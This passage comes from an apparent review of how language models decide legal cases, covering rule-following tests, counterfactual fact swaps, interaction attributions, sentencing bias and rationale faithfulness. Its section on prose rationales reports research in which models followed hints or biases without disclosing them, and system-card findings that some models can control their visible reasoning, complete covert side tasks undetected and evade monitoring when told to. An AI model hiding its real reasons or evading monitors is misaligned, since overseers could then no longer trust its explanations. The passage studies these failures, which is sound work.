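The nearest experiment on legal rules, in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), uses a car accident case. An injured passenger's pain and suffering and similar losses come to $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law doesn't, so the judge has to decide which state's law applies. A Wyoming court applies the law of the place of the accident. A South Dakota court applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case, treated in the experiment as the state where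 both parties live. If the accident happened in Kansas and both parties live in Nebraska, moving the trial from Wyoming to South Dakota changes the applicable law from Kansas's to Nebraska's, even though the facts of the accident are the same.

GPT-5 chose the expected law in all 200 runs. In an earlier experiment with the same materials, 61 US federal judges did so 52% of the time, though some may have used the discretion that South Dakota's test allows. GPT-5's result is strong evidence that its answers depended on the applicable doctrine, but the runs covered only eight versions of one case, each run 25 times. Both doctrines are also real, so GPT-5 may have relied partly on what it had learned about the two states. A cleaner test would attribute Wyoming's doctrine to South Dakota and check whether GPT-5's answer followed the doctrine. The earlier *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) similarly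 found that precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decision in a war crimes appeal.

In *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026), the supplied law did conflict with what the models had learned. The models answered multiple-choice questions about how one EU legal act affects another, for instance by repealing it. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 70.5% right from memory and 97.5% with the texts of the acts. When the researchers altered dates, scope or the relations between provisions in those texts, its score fell to 14.0%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the altered texts must have steered the model toward particular wrong answers.

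Molfetta and colleagues treat this as excessive deference to authority, which is a serious fault in a system that looks up the law. In a test of rule-following, however, a model that changes its answer when the law it is given changes is behaving correctly. The experiment doesn't settle how well the models follow a rule, because the researchers designed the edits to mislead and sometimes added irrelevant material, and the prompt allowed the models to disregard text that seemed misleading.

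In one of their tax experiments, Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed only the numbers in the statutes. When GPT-5 answered directly, it usually followed the new numbers, but less reliably than it followed the original ones.

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the law. None of them edited a rule that the model had written itself, and no published study appears to have done so for a legal decision. RLJP would suit such a test because its rules are ordinary text, so a researcher could easily delete a condition from one. But RLJP also gives the model the law article when it applies a rule. If the verdict stayed the same after someone deleted the intention to keep the goods, the model might have ignored the rule or found the missing condition in the article. To tell which, the researcher would have to repeat the test with the article removed or changed to match the edited rule.

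## What do legal models respond to in the facts of a case?

A researcher can edit a rule only if the model has written one. Another approach is to ignore what the model states, change the facts of the case and record how the output changes. The results are easiest to interpret when a program generated the cases from a rule, so the researcher already knows the correct one.

### A benefit with six conditions

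In 1993 Trevor Bench-Capon, a researcher in AI and law, invented a welfare benefit for elderly people who visit a husband or wife in hospital. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, describe his experiment and repeat it. A person qualifies if all six of these conditions hold:

- They have reached pension age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men.
- They paid at least four of their last five contributions.
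- They are married to the patient.
- They are not absent from the UK.
- Their savings do not exceed £3,000.
- They live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

Bench-Capon generated 2,400 cases, each with 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant numbers, and trained three small neural networks to predict who was eligible. The networks were right on about 99% of new cases, but they had failed to learn the conditions on age and distance. If the other five conditions held, they predicted that a person was eligible no matter how far the person was from the hospital.

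They could still score so well because a typical ineligible person failed about four conditions. A program that checks only four of the six conditions can get 98.95% of such cases right. When Bench-Capon tested the networks on ineligible people who failed exactly one condition, accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%. Training on such cases raised it to about 98%, but the networks still put pension age at about 45 for women and 50 for men.

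Steging and colleagues repeated the experiment with modern software and more data. The table shows the accuracy of their smallest network in percent. In the last two columns, all other conditions hold, so the answer depends only on age and sex in one column and only on distance and type of patient in the other.

| Training cases | Ordinary test | One failed condition | Age and sex | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
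| 2,400 ordinary | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 2,400 with one failed condition | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| 50,000 with one failed condition | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

Half the people in the distance test are eligible, so a network that ignores distance scores 50% on it. The network learned the distance condition better from 2,400 cases with one failed condition than from 50,000 ordinary ones.

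Steging and colleagues found a similar gap with a real rule from Dutch tort law, on when someone must pay for harm they caused. The rule uses ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 cases, covering about 35% of the possibilities, scored 98% to 99% on an ordinary test. One condition for payment is that the act can be imputed to the person, for example because they were at fault. When only this condition failed, they report, the largest network still predicted that the person had to pay 87.5% of the time. That figure doesn't quite fit their other results, which imply an error rate between about 48% and 72%, but either rate is very high.

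The ordinary test could hardly have revealed this, because the outcome depends on imputability alone in only 16 of the 1,024 possible cases. A network that ignored imputability and got everything else right would still score about 99%.

Court data may hide gaps in the same way. Chinese judgments include so few acquittals that they will rarely describe a defendant who took something without intending to keep it. A model trained on them could score well on theft without learning that intention matters. Lawyers could test for this by writing pairs of stories that differ in one legal condition, such as Mara's loan and Mara's sale.

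The experiments provide little evidence about language models because the networks were tiny, contained no legal knowledge before training, and received facts that someone had already sorted into fields.

### Hiding phrases and measuring the effect

A language model reads ordinary text, where one sentence can contain several facts. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, therefore hide phrases in a case and measure how the model's output changes. (They are a different team from the one that built L4L. They first posted their work in October 2024 and later revised it under the title *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment*.)

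The researchers select ten phrases and run the model on every combination of hidden and visible phrases, which makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions of the case. To hide a phrase, they replace the numbers that represent it inside the model with neutral values. For each version they record a score for the charge. If the charge is a single token (a word or part of a word) and the model gives it probability p, the score is:

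log(p / (1 − p))

A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. If a charge has several tokens, the team adds up the tokens' scores.

The next step is to divide the score among the phrases and their combinations. An AND term counts only when all its phrases are visible. For a set of phrases S, its weight is:

w(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T), summed over every subset T of S

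Here v(T) is the score when only the phrases in T are visible, and |S| and |T| are the numbers of phrases in S and T. The subsets include the empty set, for which every phrase is hidden. For two phrases, a and b, the weight of the pair is the score with both visible, minus the score with only a visible, minus the score with only b visible, plus the score with neither visible.

Suppose a model produces these invented scores for "theft" in Mara's case:

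| Visible phrases | Score | Probability of "theft" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2.0 | 12% |
| "took his bicycle" | −1.0 | 27% |
| "sold it" | −1.5 | 18% |
| Both | 2.0 | 88% |

The weight of "took his bicycle" is −1.0 − (−2.0), or 1.0. The weight of "sold it" is −1.5 − (−2.0), or 0.5. The weight of the pair is 2.0 − (−1.0) − (−1.5) + (−2.0), or 2.5. Adding the three weights to the starting score of −2.0 gives 2.0, the score with both phrases visible. Most of this increase comes from the combination, as expected if taking and selling together suggest theft much more strongly than either does alone.

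The method also uses OR terms, which count when at least one of their phrases is visible. They suit phrases that can replace each other, such as "sold it" and "kept it". The program splits each score into an AND part and an OR part, choosing the split that minimizes the total size of the weights.

### Andy's bite and Bob's shovel

Chen and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Qwen2.5-14B and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 are general models, while SaulLM-7B specializes in English-language law and BAI-Law-13B in Chinese law. The cases came from five datasets, including CAIL2018, with 100 cases for each task. Two senior lawyers chose the ten phrases in each case, and sixteen legal experts and volunteers classified them by majority vote as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden. "Forbidden" phrases are misleading, such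 as descriptions of what somebody else did.

An AND term counts as legally sound if it contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. For an OR term, the team divides the weight equally among the phrases and counts only the relevant phrases' share as sound. They then add up the absolute values of the weights and calculate what share of the total is sound. They report that less than half was sound overall, even though the models' answers were correct. In the individual cases they publish, the share ranges from 30% to 87%.

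In one case, Andy and Bob argue with Charlie. Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, causing a slight injury. Bob hits Charlie with a shovel and kills him. Asked what crime Andy committed, SaulLM answered "assault" and BAI-Law "intentional injury", and Chen and colleagues accept both as correct under the respective laws. But the sound share was only 41.5% for SaulLM and 44.5% for BAI-Law. These are some of SaulLM's weights for single phrases:

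| Phrase | Whose act it describes | Weight for "assault" |
|---|---|---|
| "slightly injured" | Andy's | 0.47 |
| "bit" | Andy's | 0.33 |
| "with a shovel" | Bob's | 0.93 |
| "injuring" | Bob's | 0.19 |
| "death" | Bob's | −1.04 |

The shovel raised the score for Andy's charge more than his own bite did. The word "death" lowered it, probably because a killing makes a murder charge more likely than an assault charge, but Bob did the killing. The model seems to have linked violent words to charges without fully tracking who did what.

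The three weights for Bob's acts nearly cancel out, adding up to 0.08, but they add 2.16 to the unsound total because the sound share ignores signs. By the team's measure, such cancellation affected between 63% and 98% of the total in all but one combination of model and dataset. A low sound share therefore doesn't mean that unsound terms tipped the decision.

The annotators' labels are also debatable. Many legal systems could hold Andy responsible for Bob's blow if the two had acted together, and the case text calls them both defendants. Three of the sixteen annotators classified Bob's "hit" as relevant to Andy's charge. The team chose simple cases to avoid such disputes, so its results may not apply to cases where relevance is the main issue.

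### A judge, a volunteer and a robbery

In another case, two men follow Andy home from work, threaten him with a knife and take his belongings. The victim's occupation makes no difference to whether this is robbery, but it changed SaulLM's output. The model classified the crime as robbery when the text described Andy as a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, but output "not mentioned" when he was a volunteer or a programmer.

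Changing one irrelevant word, the occupation, changed the answer. This is the study's clearest evidence of an unsound influence, and it doesn't depend on the weights. BAI-Law answered "robbery" for all five occupations, so not all legal models have this fault. The team added the occupations to look for such effects, so the example doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary judgments.

The sound share did not reveal the problem, since it was above 80% whether Andy was a judge or a volunteer, although only one version produced the right answer. One reason is that a term with an irrelevant phrase still counts as sound if it also contains a relevant one. The term combining Andy's occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings" counted as sound because of "belongings". Its weight fell from 0.22 to 0.06 when Andy was described as a volunteer instead of a judge, which is the kind of influence the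 study was meant to find.

The share also depends on the mix of phrases. The robbery case has three relevant phrases, seven irrelevant ones and no forbidden ones, so 896 of its 1,023 possible AND terms (88%) count as sound. The assault case has four relevant, two irrelevant and four forbidden phrases, so only 60 of its 1,023 (6%) do. Even a model that gave every AND term equal weight would score very differently on the two cases. The reported scores, 81% for one case and 41.5% for the other, are therefore weak evidence of where the model reasoned better.

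### What an exact fit can and cannot establish

Chen and colleagues prove that their AND and OR terms reproduce the model's score for all 1,024 versions of a case. They take this as support for treating the terms as patterns that the model uses, though they write only that the proof "partially guarantees" this.

The proof would work for any set of scores. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) gives the same formula for any function that assigns a number to every combination of yes-or-no inputs, and *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) applies it to "any set function". Ten phrases give 1,024 scores, and the AND terms alone, with the starting score, provide 1,024 numbers to match them, so the terms would fit even random scores perfectly.

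Part of the confusion comes from the word "faithful". *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) calls a measure of AND terms faithful if the terms can reconstruct the output for any combination of visible phrases. Calling a stated rule faithful makes the stronger claim that the rule reports what determined the output. The weights of the AND terms describe exactly how the score responds when phrases in one case are hidden, but they do not show what computation inside the model produced that response.

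Different sets of terms can describe the same behavior. Suppose the score is 0 when two phrases are both hidden and 1 when either or both are visible. A single OR term with a weight of 1 describes this. Three AND terms also describe it, with weights of 1 for each phrase and −1 for the pair. If one phrase is relevant and the other forbidden, the sound share is 50% in the first description and 33% in the second. The program would choose the OR term because its total weight is smaller. Preferring the simpler description is reasonable, but the model may not compute its score that way.

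The stronger argument for the method is that a few large terms are usually enough to closely reproduce a model's scores, which no short list could do if the scores were random. Chen and colleagues report that only about 0.5% of the terms had substantial weights, and they use a theorem to explain why. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the model's confidence doesn't drop much when phrases are hidden. This assumption seems to conflict with the choice of phrases, since the team made sure that removing all ten would substantially change the judgment.

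The small terms may also matter more than their size suggests. In a case about a fistfight, SaulLM's 50 largest terms had an average absolute weight of 0.078, while the other 2,000 or so averaged 0.005. The absolute weights of the small terms therefore add up to about 10, compared with about 4 for the top 50. Many of the small terms probably cancel out, but the fit is exact only when all the terms are included, and the sound share covers only the large ones.

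A more direct check would use the large terms to predict the effect of changes other than hiding phrases. If SaulLM really counts Bob's shovel toward Andy's charge, rewriting the story so that Bob uses his fists should lower the score for that charge. A rewritten story is also ordinary prose, while a text with a hidden phrase is unlike the model's usual input. The occupation example is already a test of this kind.

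Chen and colleagues also conclude that the models rely on simple combinations of a few phrases, which they say challenges the belief that language models can reason in long chains. The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the models had to give the charge in one word and only that answer was scored, so they could not write out any reasoning first. A model that confuses Andy's acts with Bob's when it has to answer at once might separate them correctly if it could first list who did what.

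### Larger models

There appears to be no published reply to the study, and no one seems to have repeated it on a leading model. One obstacle is that hiding a phrase this way requires changing numbers inside the model, which companies with closed models don't allow. Another is the amount of computation, since each additional phrase doubles the number of versions, and a case with 30 phrases would need more than a billion.

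*SPEX* (2025) describes a way around the second problem. The program runs the model on a selected set of masked versions, fits a simpler function to the scores and reads the important combinations from that function. It too assumes that few combinations matter. According to *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), a review, SPEX needs no access to the inside of a model, but researchers have tested it on only a handful of datasets. The review also questions comparing SPEX's combinations with human annotations that list words without grouping them. The legal study has a similar weakness, because its annotators classified phrases one at a time and never judged whether a combination made legal sense.

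Changing facts and comparing the answers is simpler and works on any model. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) did this with 16 models and 1,100 Chinese judgments. They changed facts that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial online, and left out cases where such a fact could be legally relevant. In all, they tested 65 kinds of fact, using 177,100 versions of the judgments. On average, changing one kind of fact changed the output in more than 15% of the judgments.

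Some of those changes may be random, since a model can give different answers to identical text. Hu and colleagues therefore tested whether the predicted sentences became consistently longer or shorter. For 14 of 15 models, they found more consistent shifts than chance would explain. When the defendant's sex had an effect, women generally received shorter sentences. Defendants with rural household registration tended to receive longer ones. Studies of human judges have found both patterns, so the models may have learned them from real judgments.

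The level of the court was among the facts with the most biased effects. Serious cases tend to go to higher courts, so knowing the court level helps a model predict sentences. But a judge has no legal reason to punish the same act more harshly because a higher court hears it. This may help explain why the more accurate models also tended to be more biased. When accuracy is measured against past judgments, a model can score higher by using facts that the law excludes.

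Hu and colleagues found no clear benefit from larger or newer models, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did not do significantly better than the others. But most of the models were small or mid-sized and did not reason before answering, and all of them date from July 2025 or earlier. The models also predicted sentences poorly, with an average error of more than five years. The results therefore don't show how today's leading models would do, but they are a reason to test them in the same way.

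The evidence on commercial models is mixed. Posner and Saran also varied how sympathetic the defendant appeared in the war crimes appeal they gave to GPT-4o. This had little effect on GPT-4o, though it had influenced the 31 US federal judges in the original experiment. But Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* reports on an experiment by Carissa Chen in which irrelevant remarks changed commercial models' answers to questions about the meaning of words. For instance, telling a model that red is the best color influenced its answer to whether a tomato is a vegetable. A model might well ignore an obvious appeal to sympathy and still respond to an irrelevant detail that nobody has tested.

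The fact-swapping test would work well with a model that writes a rule first, though none of these studies asked for one. A researcher could have a model write its theft rule, then change a detail the rule doesn't mention, such as the court or Mara's occupation, and run each version several times. If the verdict changes more often between versions than between repeated runs of the same text, something outside the stated rule is influencing the decision.

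## What is gained and lost compared with a free-text rationale?

Most language models explain their decisions in ordinary prose, which anyone can read and which takes almost no extra work to produce. Formal rules take more work, so they are worth using only if they reveal errors that a prose rationale would hide, without hiding others.

### One theft in three forms

Take the case in which Mara rides off on Jonas's bicycle, knows he would refuse, and advertises it for sale that evening. A model could justify its decision in free prose:

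*Mara took a bicycle that she knew was not hers and tried to sell it within hours. She clearly had no plan to give it back, and nobody could call that honest. She is guilty of theft.*

A legal syllogism separates the law, the facts and the judgment:

- Law: Anyone who dishonestly takes another person's property, intending to deprive them of it for good, commits theft.
- Facts: Mara took Jonas's bicycle although she knew he would refuse, and advertised it for sale the same evening.
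- Judgment: Mara committed theft.

The formal version consists of the theft rule with its four conditions and these facts, from which a solver derives Theft(mara, bicycle):

```
Takes(mara, bicycle)
BelongsToAnother(mara, bicycle)
Dishonest(mara, bicycle)
IntendsToDeprive(mara, bicycle)
```

Suppose the model wrongly assumes that theft requires no intention to deprive. A lawyer could find the mistake by comparing the syllogism or the formal rule with the Act. The free-text rationale never states the law, so the mistake stays hidden. The verdict is still right because Mara's intention is obvious, but the same mistake could lead the model to convict someone who only borrowed a bicycle.

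Now suppose the model knows the law but convicts Mara for the two-hour loan. "She took it without asking, knowing that he would object, and that is theft" reads smoothly and skips a condition. In a syllogism, the reader has to match the facts to the law phrase by phrase and may miss the same gap. A solver can't derive theft unless IntendsToDeprive(mara, bicycle) is among the facts. (This protection disappears if the model gives the verdict itself, since the five models that Wang and colleagues tested often went beyond their own formulas.)

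A wrong fact is harder to spot in the formal version. If the model writes IntendsToDeprive(mara, bicycle) for the loan, the line looks the same as it did for the sale. The prose gives a reason for the finding, so a reader could object that the advertisement was for a different bicycle. Prose can also express doubt, for instance that the advertisement suggests a plan to sell but may have been a joke, while the predicate can only be true or false.

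None of the three versions reveals whether the model used the reasons it gave.

### Do prose rationales report what mattered?

Researchers have mostly used prose explanations to test whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones. Turpin and colleagues (2023) added weak evidence to questions that invite social stereotypes. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) recounts that models could cite this evidence to justify biased choices, and that their explanations hid the bias.

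Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it still chose the woman in 70%. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never sex.

Their main experiment compares how much each part of a question affects the answer with how often the model mentions it. A second model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as a patient's symptoms, and rewrites the question with one concept removed or changed. The tested model answers each version 50 times. The faithfulness score is the correlation between a concept's effect on the answers and how often the model's explanations give it as a reason. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

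| Model | Social bias questions | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

In one medical question, a young woman has collapsed at cheerleading practice and refuses treatment. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, yet Claude never mentioned it. It always cited her vital signs, which had much less effect.

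Each score comes from only 30 questions, so the uncertainty is wide. Claude's medical score, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.59. The method also changes only one concept at a time, so it can miss a reason when another reason supports the same answer. All three models are long out of date, but the design would suit legal cases well.

### Hints that models use without mentioning them

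In another test, the model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with an added hint such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". If the model switches to A, the hint is the likely reason, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* found that models often followed the hint without mentioning it.

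Anthropic later wrote in several system cards (the safety reports it publishes with its models) that such tests had stopped working because newer models hardly used the hints. Redwood Research disputed this in 2026 after testing thirty models, up to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, all of which still followed some wrong hints. The GPT-5.6 models did so relatively often but rarely mentioned the hints they had followed.

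All thirty models were more open about wrong hints than about right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. This is partly because models sometimes correct their own mistakes when asked again, even without a hint. The gap shrank to 19 points when the team left out questions where this happened.

Suppose a case file contains the prosecutor's proposed sentence. If the same pattern holds in law, a model is less likely to disclose that it copied the proposal when the proposal is sensible than when it is bad. A reader would then see a reasonable sentence with reasons attached and assume the model had worked it out independently.

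The exact rates are uncertain. For the newest models, Redwood Research could read only summaries of the reasoning, because the companies don't release the full text. The rates also depend on which model judges the transcripts: measured faithfulness for the same DeepSeek-R1 reasoning was much lower with Claude 3 Opus as the judge than with Claude Opus 4.8. Redwood could not reproduce the original paper's figures for DeepSeek-R1.

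The laboratories' reports from late 2026 deal mainly with a related property, monitorability, which is how well someone can detect misbehavior by reading a model's reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes these results as "weak evidence" that the model may be harder to monitor.

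OpenAI reported a clearer decline in monitorability. Its model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models. OpenAI adds that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. The results suggest that stronger models won't automatically write more informative reasoning, but they don't show that a judgment-prediction model's rationales are false, because such a model normally isn't told to evade monitoring.

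### Can an explanation help predict the next decision?

The best evidence in favor of prose is in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (February 2026). Mayne, Kang and colleagues start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about matters such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. None of the questions was about law.

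In one example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the observer, then predicts what the first will decide about a similar patient. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The two patients differ in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

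(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the score is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. The best model's explanations removed about a third of the observer's errors. These are errors in predicting the model, so the result doesn't show that explaining an answer makes it more accurate.

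Some of the benefit has little to do with self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the score fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from having a sensible explanation of the answer, whichever model wrote it. The remaining difference is small but consistent, at 1.7 to 4.3 points depending on the model family, and is better evidence that the models report something about themselves.

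Between about 6% and 15% of explanations from the models listed in the paper were "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Someone who had accepted the first explanation as a neutral principle would have predicted the second choice incorrectly.

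Mayne and colleagues note that their score is an average, so it may not give enough assurance where every case matters. It also can't distinguish bad explanations from random behavior, although they estimate that randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall in the two models they checked.

Tests of an explanation's faithfulness may be unreliable. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) built cases in which they knew which explanation was faithful. They made one version of a model treat Berlin as the capital of France and another treat London as the capital. Both should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. A good measure should give a higher score to the explanation that matches the version being tested. All seven measures they examined often did no better than chance.

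One of the seven resembles the method of Mayne and colleagues, but it tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict the answer to the same question. That can hardly work here, because both explanations lead to "no". Their method uses changed questions, which should be more informative, so the poor result doesn't apply to it directly. The result is still a reason to distrust any single faithfulness score.

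A formal rule would make it easier to predict a model's decisions in other cases. If the model outputs a rule for theft and someone has encoded the facts of the next thousand cases, a program can compute what the rule implies for each one without an observer's guesswork. Any mismatch with the model's decisions then counts directly against the rule, whereas a mismatch with a prose explanation may mean that the observer misread it.

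### Law, facts, judgment

A model can also organize its prose without turning it into logic. Jiang and Yang (2023), in *Legal Syllogism Prompting*, added two sentences to the prompt. In one, they explained that in a legal syllogism the law is the major premise, the facts are the minor premise and the judgment is the conclusion. In the other, they told the model to use this form. They tested GPT-3 on 800 cases from CAIL2018, 100 for each of eight common charges.

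GPT-3 predicted the right charge in 64.5% of cases when it answered directly, 58.8% when it reasoned step by step, and 68.5% when it used a syllogism. For theft, the figures were 92%, 82% and 94%. Jiang and Yang chose charges on which the model already did fairly well, because it scored only about 30% on the wider test set. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but its examples show what the syllogism format changes.

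In one case, a man took a phone from someone's coat. He later surrendered to the police, and the victim wrote a letter expressing understanding. When GPT-3 reasoned step by step, it listed all these facts and found him guilty of "theft and surrender". When it used a syllogism, it stated the law on theft first, listed only the taking, and answered "theft". Starting with the law kept irrelevant facts out of the decision on the charge. But surrender can reduce a sentence, so leaving it out would be a mistake if the model also had to predict the prison term.

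The format also exposed errors that would not have been visible from the answer alone. In one case, GPT-3 wrongly wrote that negligently causing serious injury constitutes intentional injury. In another, it reached the right answer, robbery, but cited Article 266 instead of Article 263. A program could catch the second error by looking up the article, but catching the first requires some knowledge of the law.

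In *Syllogistic Reasoning for Legal Judgment Analysis*, Deng, Pei and colleagues had the model retrieve the article from a library of laws. Their minor premise also has fixed parts: the offender, the offender's intention or negligence, the interest the law protects, and the act with its time, place and consequences. ChatGPT drafted the analyses, and 22 people with legal training corrected 11,239 of them. The team concluded that the syllogism helped the models of 2023, though the task remained difficult for them.

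### Reasons attached to each predicate

Sadowski and Chudziak (2025), in *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting*, use a method closer to formal logic. Their example is hearsay in US law, which is roughly a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove what the statement asserts. In one case, an officer asks Martin whether he punched James, and Martin smiles and nods. The question is whether his nod is hearsay on the issue of whether he punched James.

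The model first identifies the statement (the nod), the claim it conveys (that Martin punched James) and the disputed issue. It then decides which predicates apply, such as IsStatement and IsOutOfCourt, and gives a reason in prose for each. Finally, a solver applies this rule, where s is the statement, l the issue and a the claim:

IsStatement(s) ∧ IsOutOfCourt(s) ∧ ∃a (HasAssertion(s, a) ∧ IntroducedForLegalIssue(s, l) ∧ ProvesTruthOfAssertion(s, l))

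The reasons address the main weakness of the formal theft case, as LexGuard's links from facts to passages do. Next to IsOutOfCourt, a reviewer can read the explanation that Martin nodded to an officer at the scene.

The table shows percent accuracy on a test of about 95 questions. In the third column, the model receives the definitions and does everything in one step without a solver. In the fourth, it works in separate steps and the solver gives the verdict. This version also uses paired predicates, such as IsInCourt and IsOutOfCourt, so that the model must choose between them.

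| Model | Direct, with examples | Step by step | Definitions, no solver | Separate steps and solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 78.7 | 81.9 | 84.0 | 93.6 |
| o3-mini | 79.8 | 73.4 | 77.7 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.4 | 71.3 | 77.7 | 74.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.7 | 76.6 | 73.4 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 75.5 | 71.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.8 | 84.0 | 72.3 | 62.8 |

The full method helped o1 a lot and o3-mini a little. (The paper reports an F1 score of 0.867 for o3-mini, but the precision and recall it reports imply about 0.80.) Claude did much better with ordinary step-by-step prose than with the full method. With the solver, Claude found every instance of hearsay, but almost half of the cases it classified as hearsay were not. A solver doesn't misapply rules, so the errors must come from the predicates Claude assigned or from the definitions, which computer scientists wrote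 without legal experts.

Sadowski and Chudziak attribute part of o1's gain to the solver. But their version without a solver also merges the separate steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the solver's effect. Comparing the solver version with a model that works in separate steps and then applies the rule itself would show how much the solver adds.

### Checking prose after the model has written it

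VeriCoT, the system by Feng and colleagues, leaves the model free to reason in prose and translates each step into logic afterward. If a step needs a concept that the formulas don't yet have, such as a person's age in a given year, a language model adds it to the vocabulary and tries again, up to three times. A step can then fail for one of three reasons:

- It is untranslatable, because the model can't express it in the supported logic.
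- It contradicts something already established.
- It is ungrounded, because the system finds no acceptable premises from which it would follow.

Ungrounded steps were the most common problem, which fits how easily assumptions go unstated in prose. For example, "She advertised it, so she meant to keep it from him" needs a premise linking the advertisement to her intent.

Failing the check is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. On the tax questions, about 79% of the chains that failed had the right answer (calculated from the published figures), compared with 87% of those that passed. Two stricter methods passed fewer chains (4.8% and 6.8%, compared with VeriCoT's 15.2%), but a larger share of the chains they passed were right (94.1% and 92.0%).

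Feng and colleagues also returned the errors to the model and had it revise its reasoning. The pass rate on the tax questions rose to 25.2%, but accuracy rose only from 80.0% to 81.4%. The revisions mostly made the reasoning easier to verify and seldom changed the answer.

VeriCoT tests whether the written argument is logically coherent, not whether it faithfully reflects how the model reached its decision. If the model decided on other grounds, revising the argument until it passes could make that harder to notice.

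### Comparing the three forms

Zaman and Srivastava note that models can explain themselves in free text with few resources, and Mayne and colleagues call such explanations accessible and expressive. But accessible explanations can mislead. The opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people found explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. According to the paper, the most faithful kinds of explanation are also often the hardest for non-experts to follow, which probably applies to formal rules as well.

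In the table, "structured prose" means a syllogism or a similar fixed layout in which the model still gives the verdict.

| | Formal rules with a solver | Structured prose | Free prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness | Only what the predicates cover; exceptions and duties may need special logics | Ordinary language, in a fixed order | Anything the model can put into words |
| Mechanical checking | A solver tests whether the rules are consistent and whether the decision follows | A program can look up the cited article, but not test the argument | Only after translation into logic; 15.2% of chains passed on tax questions |
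| Cost | About ten model calls and 107 seconds per case in L4L | Two extra sentences in the prompt for a syllogism | Minimal |
| Nuance | Each condition is true or false; vague terms need a person or a model | Keeps to the elements of the charge; left out the phone thief's surrender | Can express doubt and include side facts; GPT-3 treated the surrender as a crime |
| Ease of reading | Probably hard for non-experts | A form that lawyers learn as students | Easy, but can persuade when wrong |
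| Evidence of faithfulness | Certain from the formulas to the verdict, but not for the choice of facts | No test in law; outside it, twelve models followed edits to comparable structures in 22% to 46% of cases on average | Helps predict a model's behavior on average, but about 6% to 15% of explanations are highly misleading |

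## Can judges, lawyers and the people affected check the rules?

People can inspect a rule before a decision, but this protects people only if the inspectors notice when the rule is wrong. Researchers often call formal rules "interpretable" without testing whether they are. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, examined 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about time. None had tested it on anyone other than the authors, so Siu and colleagues ran their own experiment.

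### Capture the flag

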